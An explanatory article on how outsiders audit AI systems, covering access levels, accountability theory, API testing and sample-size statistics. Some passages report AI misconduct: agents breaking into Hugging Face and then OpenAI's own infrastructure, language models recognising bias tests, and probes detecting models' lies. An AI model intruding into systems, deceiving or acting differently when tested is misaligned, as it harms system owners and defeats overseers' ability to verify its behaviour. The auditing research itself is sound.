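# Examinability of AI Systems: How Outsiders Get the Information They Need to Test Them

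## Who examines AI systems, and what there is to examine

In an outside examination of an AI system, people who neither built nor run the system investigate how it behaves and whether its makers' claims about it are true. Regulators, auditors, academic researchers, journalists and expert witnesses all do this work. Other industries have had an equivalent for decades. American carmakers, for example, check and publish the fuel economy of their own vehicles, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) presents this arrangement as a pattern for AI.

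An agency can buy a car and test it on rollers, but much of an AI system sits on its owner's computers, and outsiders see only what the owner chooses to show them or is legally required to show. "Examinability" is the degree to which outsiders can get the information they need to answer their own questions about a system. The term is not established, and writers on the subject more often use "inspectability", "auditability" or "reviewability", which have closely related meanings.

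### Models and systems

Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loan applications. At its centre is a model, a formula whose numbers a computer has worked out from the records of past loans, a process known as training. A very small credit model might use two facts about an applicant: m, the number of payments missed in the past year, and d, the share of income that goes on debt. It combines them into a sum,

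z = −3 + 0.8m + 2d

and converts the sum into a probability that the applicant will fail to repay:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For someone who has missed one payment and spends half their income on debt, z is −1.2 and p is about 23%. Here −3, 0.8 and 2 are the model's weights, and 23% is an output probability. Working credit models use many more facts. A neural network also computes layers of intermediate values, called activations, before it reaches a result. The activations change with each applicant, while the weights stay the same.

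To grant or refuse loans, the bank needs more than the formula. It needs a rule, such as turning down anyone whose probability of default is above 20%, software that fetches the applicant's credit history, and a screen on which a clerk reads the result. The model and these other parts together make up the system. The parts may exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which a program sends inputs to a system and receives its outputs. An outsider's program can use the same channel if the bank opens it. The system may also keep a log, which records inputs, outputs, versions and actions while the system runs.

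A chatbot that uses tools has the same parts on a far larger scale. Its model, a large language model, takes the text so far and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Around the model are standing instructions from the operator (the company that offers the chatbot to the public), filters that block some requests and replies, and tools such as a search engine or a calendar. When a user asks to move a meeting, the model produces text that names the calendar tool and the new time. The surrounding software carries out that command and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces the reply that the user reads. A full log would include the calendar command as well as the conversation. The operator may also be the developer, the company that trained the model, or it may rent the model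 through an API.

European law draws the line between model and system in much the same place. A recital of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, states that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission says that AI agents, a loose name for products like the chatbot with a calendar, typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems because they usually have some form of interface. The terms are not firmly settled, though. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that older definitions fit large language models poorly, since these are not obviously models *of* anything, and that the boundary matters because lawmakers seek to give model providers and system providers different duties.

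It also matters to anyone testing the product. If the bank raises its limit from 20% to 25%, the applicant above gets the loan, even though the model's weights have not changed. A finding about a model may therefore not hold for the system around it, and vice versa.

### Four kinds of access

What an outsider can find out about an AI system depends first on the access the developer or operator gives. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) took three categories of access from security and software testing and added a fourth.

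- **Black-box access.** The examiner chooses inputs and sees outputs, and nothing else. At the bank, the examiner submits invented applicants and reads "granted" or "refused". Submitting the same applicant without the missed payment turns the refusal into a grant. Cen and Alur point out that anyone who types a question into ChatGPT has access of this kind.
- **Grey-box access.** The examiner also sees some internal values, such as output probabilities. Now the change reads as a fall from 23% to 12%. Smaller effects show up as well: cutting the applicant's debt share from 50% to 45% lowers the probability to 21%, which is still a refusal and which a black-box examiner would have recorded as no change at all.
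- **White-box access.** The examiner has the weights and activations and is free to run and modify the model. The 0.8 that penalises missed payments is there to read, and the examiner can set it to zero and count how many refusals disappear. (A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can read them off one by one like this.)
- **Outside-the-box access.** The examiner gets information about the system: training data, code, documents, internal test results, conversations with staff. At the bank this would reveal which past loans went into the training, and who chose the 20% limit and why.

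The boundaries between these types of access are not sharp. Casper and colleagues describe many degrees of grey-box access, up to "de facto white-box" access, in which examiners can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. Outside-the-box access also varies, from a model card, which gives only high-level details, to the complete documentation of training and testing.

White-box access does not include everything on the list. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, access to the weights does not let an examiner evaluate the training data, the source code or the developer's methods. An examiner with every weight in the bank's model would still not know where the 20% came from. Researchers disagree about how much of this a sound audit needs. Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as the minimum, while Casper and colleagues argue for much more.

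### Actors and forums

The most common reason to examine an AI system is to hold somebody to account. Writers on algorithms most often borrow their description of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

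The relationship usually has three stages. If the actor is the bank and the forum is a financial ombudsman, the bank first supplies information, perhaps its refusal rates and the reasons for them. The ombudsman then questions whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and finally passes judgement. Bovens requires only that the actor could face consequences, which need not come from the forum itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices can often only expose a failure and recommend a remedy, leaving a parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible.

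On this definition, transparency is not accountability, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular forum scrutinising it. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) draws a related distinction between push and pull: operators push information out under a duty of transparency, while people who want to understand or challenge a system have to pull out what they need. Examination belongs mostly to the pull side, and to the second of Bovens's stages, in which the forum moves from listening to asking questions.

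Bovens wrote about European public authorities. Wieringa (2020) applied the scheme to algorithms in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, after a systematic review of 242 articles. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models* (2021) quotes the resulting definition in full. The actors in this definition include decision makers, developers and users, each answerable for their own use, design or decisions. The forums may be formal or informal, and inside or outside the organisation. An account may cover part or all of the system. For the credit system, the firm that trained the model could answer for the training data, and the bank's managers for the 20% limit. They might answer to the bank's internal auditors, a regulator, a court or a newspaper.

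With so many actors, outsiders struggle to establish who contributed what, a difficulty that Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* examines an accident in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to detect correctly. The safety driver was distracted and did not brake in time. The manufacturer's emergency brake was switched off because it interfered with the autonomous driving. The paper sketches several causal diagrams of the accident. In one, the driver directly influences the car's path and is among those accountable, while in another the driver has no direct influence and is not accountable. To choose between the diagrams, outsiders need facts about how the car worked, which they have to get from the companies involved.

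Different forums also ask for different information and apply different standards, which is known as the problem of many eyes. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and says there may be more. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows how much two standards can differ. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, meaning people it rated as likely to reoffend who did not. The developer, relying on the same underlying data, replied that the scores were calibrated, so that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race.

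Johnson, an applied ethicist at the University of Virginia, finds the debate on algorithmic accountability too narrow because it concentrates on algorithms and their opacity. Johnson modifies the borrowed scheme, keeping its actors and forums but treating accountability as a social practice that also depends on the parties' shared beliefs and norms. This criticism seems fair, because better access to a model helps little when people don't agree on who must answer to whom.

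### The examiners

An examiner and a forum can be the same body, as when a regulator tests a bank's system and then rules on it, but they are often separate. An expert witness examines a system for a court, and a journalist or researcher may publish a finding without knowing whether any forum will take it up.

Examiners also differ in who pays them. Cen and Alur use "external auditor" only for an independent party hired by the organisation being audited, under a contract that typically sets the scope of the audit. Their "third-party auditors", who include regulators, journalists and non-profits, have no such contract. Other writers use the two terms more loosely, but the distinction matters because an auditor whose contract fixes the scope may not be free to pursue a question that comes up during the audit.

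Vadlamani and colleagues describe the access each group typically has. The questions in the middle column are based on their examples of audit tasks, adapted to the bank.

| Examiner | What it may want to know about the credit system | Typical access |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and government agencies | Does it comply with privacy and consumer-protection law? | Grey-box or white-box |
| Trusted third-party auditors | Do the bank's documents and its own tests stand up? | Grey-box |
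| Researchers and civil society groups | Do refusals fall more heavily on some groups than on others? | Black-box |
| Users | Why did it produce this strange result? | Black-box |

The bank's own staff typically have white-box access. The table describes common arrangements, but in practice examiners can get less than it lists. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that, as far as was publicly known, developers who invited outsiders to audit their most advanced systems had given them black-box access and limited documentation.

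Examiners also differ in when they examine a system. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system: examiners, creators, operators, people who make decisions with its help, people affected by those decisions, and people whose data was used to train it. Some examiners test a system for safety, ideally before it is deployed, and study outputs it might produce. Auditors and forensic investigators come later and study outputs it has already produced. Cen and Alur similarly distinguish prospective from retrospective audits, but they count an audit of a system already in use as prospective if it tests situations that have not yet arisen.

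Examiners who arrive later can be unexpected. Tomsett and colleagues describe a scenario in which a judge consults a risk model before deciding on bail, the defendant appeals, and the defendant's lawyers become examiners. The lawyers care about a single decision, whereas a researcher looking for discrimination would want thousands. They need the decision and its explanation, either stored or regenerated exactly. They may also want to ask what would have happened if one fact about the defendant had been different, which requires the system to respond as it would have on the day of the decision. Tomsett and colleagues warn that this could be very costly if the model keeps updating itself in response to its surroundings.

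## What makes a system examinable

### Disclosure and inspection

A company can publish information about its AI system, or it can let outsiders try the system and see what it does. *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability* (Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, 2023) defines both approaches. A transparency mechanism is any disclosure about a system's development or use that lets a forum check, for example, whether the design decisions were suitable and whether the operator uses the system as described. An inspectability mechanism lets a third party explore the behaviour and properties of a system and its parts, such as the training data. A mechanism counts as an inspectability mechanism only if the forum can ask questions and judge.

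The bank in the credit example would be transparent if it announced that its model classifies 90% of past borrowers correctly. Inspection would let an outsider check this figure by running the model on borrowers with a known history and counting the errors.

Hauer and colleagues followed a system's development from its first requirements to its evaluation in use. They found fifteen kinds of information that a developer or operator could disclose, including how people labelled the training data and what the operator hopes to achieve, but only three ways of making a system inspectable.

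| What outsiders get | What they can do with it | Estimated cost | Reasons for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data, in full or through queries that return only averages and totals | Judge whether the data suits its purpose and represents vulnerable groups | Medium | Data is valuable, the law restricts its use, and answers must not identify individuals |
| The system's output for any input they choose | Test claims about accuracy, or see whether changing an applicant's age from 23 to 65 changes the decision | High | Access needs protection, and outsiders could copy the system or learn to game it |
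| The system's output in operation | See how it treats real cases, for example by surveying people it has assessed or sending in test candidates | High | Experiments must not expose people's data or alter their treatment, and trade secrets may leak |

By contrast, Hauer and colleagues rate all fifteen disclosures as low-cost, but warn that publishing requirements or goals can have expensive consequences. For example, the operator of an Austrian system that predicts jobseekers' risk of staying unemployed had to take part in several public debates after activists and scientists called it discriminatory. The ratings are rough estimates and leave out the work of producing the documents. The paper also excludes generative AI, so the ratings apply to systems that score or classify. A company that sells a chatbot through an API already lets customers submit inputs of their choice, so the "high"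 rating probably overstates the cost there, though the risk of copying remains.

Hauer and colleagues consider source code neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding how a system behaves, although people who want a company to open up its algorithm often ask for it. They distinguish the code that trains a model from the code that contains the finished model and applies it to new cases. An outsider could not tell from the training code how the bank treats applicants, because the trained model also depends on the data, on settings that developers usually keep outside the code and, for some methods, on the order in which the data arrives. Outsiders usually don't need the code, because they can submit made-up applications and study the decisions.

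This argument is convincing for the training code but weaker for the code that contains the finished model. Anyone who reads the three-number credit formula can work out every score it will give. Larger models can't be understood by reading them, but anyone who can run one can experiment with it without asking the operator for anything.

### Auditability and reviewability

"Auditability" is the more common word, and its definitions vary. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions about an AI system. The material may be static, such as a record of design decisions, or dynamic, such as a log from the running system. The paper's requirements come from two industrial projects. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract details from environmental permits, and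 staff wanted to know the system's average confidence in each type of detail over time. The other dealt with health data, and one question was whether the software had checked users' consent when it collected the data. An auditor with a good log can answer both questions without submitting a test input, although *AuditMAI* also counts test cases as a form of audit question.

Auditability under this definition, like examinability, depends on the auditor and the question as well as the system. The main difference is that Waltersdorfer and colleagues require an auditor to be authorised. Read strictly, that requirement excludes a journalist who tests a product without the operator's consent.

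Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, treat auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed for compliance with ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. Transparency and explainability help, but in their account a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable. An audit in this sense requires standards to assess the system against, and the *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, similarly defines an AI audit as an evaluation against transparent criteria. Examination can begin without such criteria, as when a researcher wants to know how a chatbot answers teenagers who ask about dieting but leaves others to decide what the answers should be.

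Verma and colleagues cite COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, as a failure of auditability. Its developer kept the formula secret, and outsiders could see little beyond the input questionnaire. Yet Verma and colleagues also describe ProPublica's study of the same tool as an audit. The two descriptions are compatible if auditability depends on the question being asked. Reporters with records of scores and later arrests could compare error rates between groups, but could not find out how the formula weighted a defendant's answers.

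*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes the idea of "reviewability" from English administrative law. Courts applying that law generally ask whether a public body reached its decision properly, not whether the decision was right. The body must, for instance, consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. To apply that rule to an automated decision, a reviewer would look at the factors the designers selected, the training data and the information the operator entered in the particular case. The reviewer would not need to understand how the model works internally.

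Such a review depends on records, so Cobbe and colleagues ask organisations to keep them at every stage, from the decision to commission a system to later investigations. They say the records should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people likely to ask for an account. Too many or too few documents can hide a problem, and incomplete records can lead people to misplace blame.

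Verma and colleagues treat reviewability as part of auditability, and all four groups of researchers consider data, people and procedures as well as the model. They differ mostly in how they think outsiders should get information. Cobbe and colleagues rely chiefly on records, while Hauer and colleagues put more weight on experiments. Experiments can help when nobody kept a record, and records can show managers' reasons, which an experimenter can't work out from outputs alone.

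### Six conditions

Examinability covers both experiments and records. It requires no agreed standard and no official status for the examiner. More exactly, a system is examinable to the extent that an outsider with a question about it can

1. reach the system or the relevant records,
2. choose the question,
3. get answers from the real system,
4. repeat the test,
5. spend enough time and computing power on it, and
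6. report the result.

This list is a synthesis, and none of the works cited here sets out all six conditions. Each condition is included because an examination can fail if that condition alone is missing. A "question" here means what the examiner wants to know, such as whether the bank refuses young applicants more often than older ones. Answering it might take thousands of test inputs, or none if the bank's log is good enough.

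**Reach.** Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who asked how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies and got no answer, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected by intellectual property rights. Researchers also have trouble getting information. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which promised access to data came only after repeated delays, or not at all.

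**Choice of question.** In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers found when they examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but the terms limited them to seven agreed questions and a fixed period. Earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure were out of scope, so the investigation could not establish how those events were related to the break-in.

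**The real system.** Meta runs a searchable archive of the advertisements on its platforms. Godinot and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators had access and chose their own search terms, but the results made the platform appear to have fewer scam advertisements than it did. Even slight tampering can matter. In a test with 200 people from each of two groups, changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so a company can hide a one-point gap by changing two answers out of 400.

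**Repetition.** Godinot and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of political polarisation during which Facebook's algorithm changed without notice. After such a change, researchers can't be sure that all their measurements concern the same algorithm, and a second team can't check the result by running the study again. The Hugging Face investigation had a related weakness. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the researchers could not query the main model involved. They therefore could not replay an episode with that model and change one circumstance to see whether it would behave differently.

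**Time and computing power.** OpenAI and the investigators originally planned two days on site, but the work took six. OpenAI invited the team back twice, first to clarify how it had assembled the datasets and to run more experiments, and later to examine a more complete set of transcripts. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 very long transcripts were available, far more than three people could read. METR estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI, mostly to have AI agents do the reading, and says the reading agents were often unreliable. A team with the same transcripts and seven questions, but without the extra days and credits, would have learned much less.

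**Reporting.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report to the company contained over a hundred. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that mattered to the conclusions. If OpenAI could have suppressed the report, three people would have known the answers and nobody else could have used them. METR acknowledges that its staff worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

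Examinability is a matter of degree because most of these conditions are. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident met each of them in part.

### Examinable for whom, and for what

Whether the conditions hold depends first on the question and how it is worded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the idea of auditability to single claims. A claim is auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable, whatever the logs contain. In an invented example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March 2026, under version 3 of a written policy, and names three logs that would show whether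 it is true.

The possible verdicts are "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable", and they require different amounts of evidence. One unapproved email contradicts the claim, as long as the log of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records cover every email in scope and that each email complied. The same logs can therefore be enough to contradict a claim but not to support it.

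Goyal and colleagues measured how the question affects what an examiner needs. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. For each task they varied the probe's access to the model's internal values, the number of queries, and the probe's size, which stood in for computing power.

In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Using more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so they already contain what the examiner needs.

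Detecting a dishonest developer, who sometimes replaced the model's answer to one query with its answer to another, was harder. Probes given only yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, regardless of their size or the number of queries. They improved only when given more of the model's internal values.

The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.90 for probes with 3,000 transcripts but no activations. Thirty times as many transcripts therefore didn't quite make up for the missing activations on average, though extra transcripts could do so for one model, Mistral. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can't get one resource can sometimes negotiate for more of another.

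These exchange rates may not generalize. The classifiers in the first two tasks were small and trained on synthetic data, and other audit methods might achieve more with the same resources. The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. But the experiments show that no single level of access suits every question.

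How examinable a system is also depends on who examines it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can obtain, not by institutional role, because the same party may have different access in different incidents. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model can read its own logs and standing instructions but not the model's weights. A regulator who arrives after an accident typically starts with inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible from outside. The examiner's skill matters too. Cobbe and colleagues want records that their likely readers can understand, since a court may be unable to use a log that an engineer reads easily.

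The effect of a budget is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the bank refuses 30% of older applicants and 35% of younger ones, and an examiner submits n randomly chosen applications from each group. The 95% margin of error on the measured difference is

1.96 × √((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / n)

With 50 applications from each group, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the examiner can't reliably detect the real difference of 5 points. The margin falls below 2 points with 5,000 from each group, which makes the difference clear, even though the bank, the question and the type of access are the same. If the bank allows only a hundred queries, its system is barely examinable by this examiner on this question.

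### Hard cases

Some developers publish a model's weights but not the data or records behind them. Publishing the weights makes the model's behaviour about as examinable as it can be, because an examiner can download them, test the model for as long as the computing budget lasts, and keep an unchanging copy for others to check, all without the developer watching. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that models such as Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek have spread more widely partly because users can evaluate them independently.

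Outsiders can't answer some questions about a model's history by inspecting its weights. One example, from Waltersdorfer and colleagues, is which measures against bias the developers took while building the model. The developers may not be able to answer either. Hauer and colleagues note that people who didn't document how they collected a dataset often can't reconstruct the process afterwards. Findings about a model also don't automatically apply to the products built on it.

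The label "open" is little help in judging whether a system is examinable. AcaWiki's *Unlocking AI Transparency* summarises a framework, proposed by Michele Herman in 2025, that classifies openness by the access people get for evaluation rather than by their right to reuse or redistribute the components. A licence that allows testing but forbids resale would suit an examiner.

If a chatbot API's model changes every week, anyone with an account can still ask it whatever they choose, and a test that takes a few days can give a sound answer about the current version. A test that takes ten days mixes results from at least two versions, and nobody can repeat either test if the company withdraws the old versions. The company could largely solve this by labelling each version and keeping it available for a while.

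Without that help, the examiner can still track how the service changes by sending the same questions every week and recording the date of each answer. Waltersdorfer and colleagues argue for regular, automated auditing of this sort. Some systems change too fast for weekly tests. Verma and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter in 2016. It was producing racist messages within 24 hours, so even a careful test on the morning of its release would have been out of date the next day.

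An examiner who has full access but is banned from publishing can answer any question, but only privately. The effect of the ban depends on how far it extends. A financial regulator, for example, may keep a bank's model secret and still use what it finds to order changes, and the bank can contest the finding before a court that sees the evidence. That regulator meets the reporting condition because its finding reaches a forum that can act on it and check it. According to AcaWiki, Herman's framework allows for such arrangements by giving defined parties private access under confidentiality.

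If the ban covers every forum, outsiders hear nothing from the examiner or, at best, a statement without details that all is well. Verma and colleagues report that the public and other outsiders don't regard companies' internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. An outside examiner who can't speak has much the same problem. A narrower ban that protects the weights and customer data but lets the examiner disclose the method and conclusion does far less damage, though other researchers may be unable to check the details.

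When a developer picks the inputs for a demonstration, genuine answers show that the system can handle those inputs at least once, but not how often it fails. Suppose it fails on one input in ten. A developer who tries a thousand inputs in private will have about 900 successes to choose from and can easily show an audience twenty in a row. If the audience picked twenty inputs at random, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9^20, or about 12%.

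A demonstration in which only the developer types is closer to transparency than to examination, even though the audience watches a live system. It would become a brief examination if the developer let someone in the audience type. For a similar reason, *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for AI in education, requires that schools and other institutions be able to have independent third parties inspect a product, and not have to rely solely on interfaces that the vendor controls or figures that the vendor reports.

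## Testing through an API: what chosen questions can establish

Someone with an account on a company's API can choose the inputs, which the audience at a demonstration usually can't do. A program can send the inputs and collect the answers, so one person can ask thousands of questions and count the results.

### From a claim to a result

To test a system through an API, an examiner states a claim, chooses a population of inputs, sends a sample of them, scores the outputs and infers something about the system.

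The claim has to be specific, as in Zhao's example of the approved emails. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) want examiners who test robustness to state the lowest acceptable result and the test conditions, because an image classifier that handles random noise may still fail in fog.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports an early and influential API test. In April and May 2017, the researchers tested three commercial APIs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label the face in a photograph as male or female. They wanted to know whether the labels were equally accurate for women and men with darker and lighter skin. About 80% of the people in one existing collection of test photographs and 86% in another had lighter skin, so they built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270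 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type. The researchers then sent the portraits to each API and counted the wrong labels.

Overall, the APIs were right for 88% to 94% of the portraits, but error rates differed widely between groups. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing*. The last two columns of the table give the gap between the best and worst groups in each year, in percentage points.

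| API | Darker women, error in 2017 | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

The 2017 results might have been due to poorer photographs from the African parliaments. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were good quality and covered a wide range of skin types. The pattern remained, and Microsoft's API misclassified only darker-skinned women in this group. The test could not show why the APIs failed, because the companies did not say what data they had trained on.

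The follow-up also covered two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's API was wrong for 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's for 23%. Public criticism may therefore have prompted the improvements at the other three, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison is weak evidence at most.

### Why query access is the minimum

Cen and Alur argue for query access because the alternatives don't show how a particular model behaves. A company could show an examiner its training data, its training procedure, or the "skeleton" of its system, meaning the architecture and the way the parts connect. Any of these can reveal a bad decision. Around 2017, for example, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. An outsider who had seen the formula might have made the company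 justify it long before a whistleblower publicised the problem in 2021. But the same data, procedure or skeleton can produce many different models, some fairer or more accurate than others, so an examiner has to test the model itself.

Querying is the weakest form of access to a finished model, so it is the easiest for a company to accept. It lets an examiner try situations that haven't come up yet and use the same test on systems with very different designs. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting the parts. They acknowledge that queries can't reveal what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice or how to fix a fault.

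They overstate the case when they write that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, whereas human recruiters can behave better when they know someone is watching. A company can serve a different model from the one it advertises, and language models can often recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the requests had been for. When the request compared candidates who were identical except for their names, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

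### Who has to prove what

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers health questions, and an examiner suspects that it refuses more often when people write in a learner's English. A regulator allows a gap of up to 4 percentage points between the refusal rates. In Cen and Alur's notation, the examiner calculates

g = |r₁ − r₂| − η

where r₁ and r₂ are the two refusal rates and η is the permitted gap, here 0.04. The chatbot complies if g is zero or less. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the same kind of rule for language models that sort people's applications or messages into categories, and leaves the size of the permitted gap to whoever commissions the audit.

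The examiner sees only a sample, so chance could produce a gap or hide one. A hypothesis test starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, which the examiner rejects only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the presumption is that the chatbot complies, a false positive occurs when the examiner concludes that a compliant chatbot breaks the rule, and a false negative occurs when the examiner fails to detect a real violation.

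Whether the regulator presumes compliance matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the examiner sends the chatbot 100 questions in each kind of English and it refuses 10 of each. The margin of error on the difference in refusal rates is about 8 percentage points. The company passes if the regulator presumes compliance, because the examiner has not shown a violation, but fails if the regulator presumes non-compliance, because the company has not shown that the gap is within 4 points. With 1,000 questions of each kind and the same refusal rates, the margin would fall below 3 points and the company would pass either way.

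Cen and Alur find this problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't specify the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, employers do best by releasing as little data as they can. Statistical significance can also only count against a null hypothesis, so an auditor who presumes that a tool is fair may never reach it if the tool really is fair.

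### How many queries

The number of queries depends on how small a difference the examiner wants to be able to detect. To find out whether two refusal rates p₁ and p₂ differ at all, the examiner needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

queries in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means that the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For refusal rates of 10% and 14%,

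n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1204) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,030

or 2,060 queries in all. One such test in five would still miss the difference. Detecting a gap half as large, between 10% and 12%, takes about 3,830 queries per group.

Other failures, such as advice to take a lethal dose, matter even when they are very rare. If the chatbot fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After 3,000 queries without a failure, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, or up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the examiner would need about three million answers without a failure.

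*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that an examiner who knows nothing about a system except its replies must try every possible input to be certain that none causes a failure, because the last one could. The paper also gives the chance that a random sample misses every failure. If 100 out of a million possible questions trigger a failure, 3,000 random queries will miss all 100 about 74% of the time.

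Both the 1,030 and the 0.1% depend on how the examiner sampled the inputs, and they apply only to the population the questions came from. Results from 3,000 medical exam questions are weak evidence of how the chatbot responds to worried parents, and weaker evidence of how it responds to people who deliberately look for ways around its rules. The queries also have to be independent. An examiner could reach 3,000 by rewording 30 questions a hundred times each, but if the chatbot treats every version of a question alike, the true sample size is 30 and the upper limit on the failure rate is nearly 10%.

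### Changing one thing at a time

Two random samples of health questions will differ in more than their English, so in a paired test the examiner sends each question twice and changes only the attribute of interest. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of Cen and Alur's argument, describes a 2004 study that used this method on employers. Researchers answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

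Pairing can save many queries. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, calculate the smallest difference that a paired test can detect with 80% power as

2.80 × s / √n

where n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. Suppose the chatbot refuses 9% of questions in both versions, 5% only in learner's English and 1% only in standard English. The refusal rates are 14% and 10% as before, but s is only about 0.24, so about 290 pairs are enough. That is 580 queries instead of 2,060.

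Language models often give different answers to the same question, so an examiner also needs to know how often repeating a prompt changes the answer. Young and Matthews had models rate patients' pain and choose a treatment, varying only the patient's race and sex or the patient's name. Ministral-3 gave different pain ratings in 35% of pairs of identical prompts. In the larger of the two studies, changing the patient's details typically changed the answer only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the same prompt did. Without the repeats, an examiner could have mistaken much of this instability for bias.

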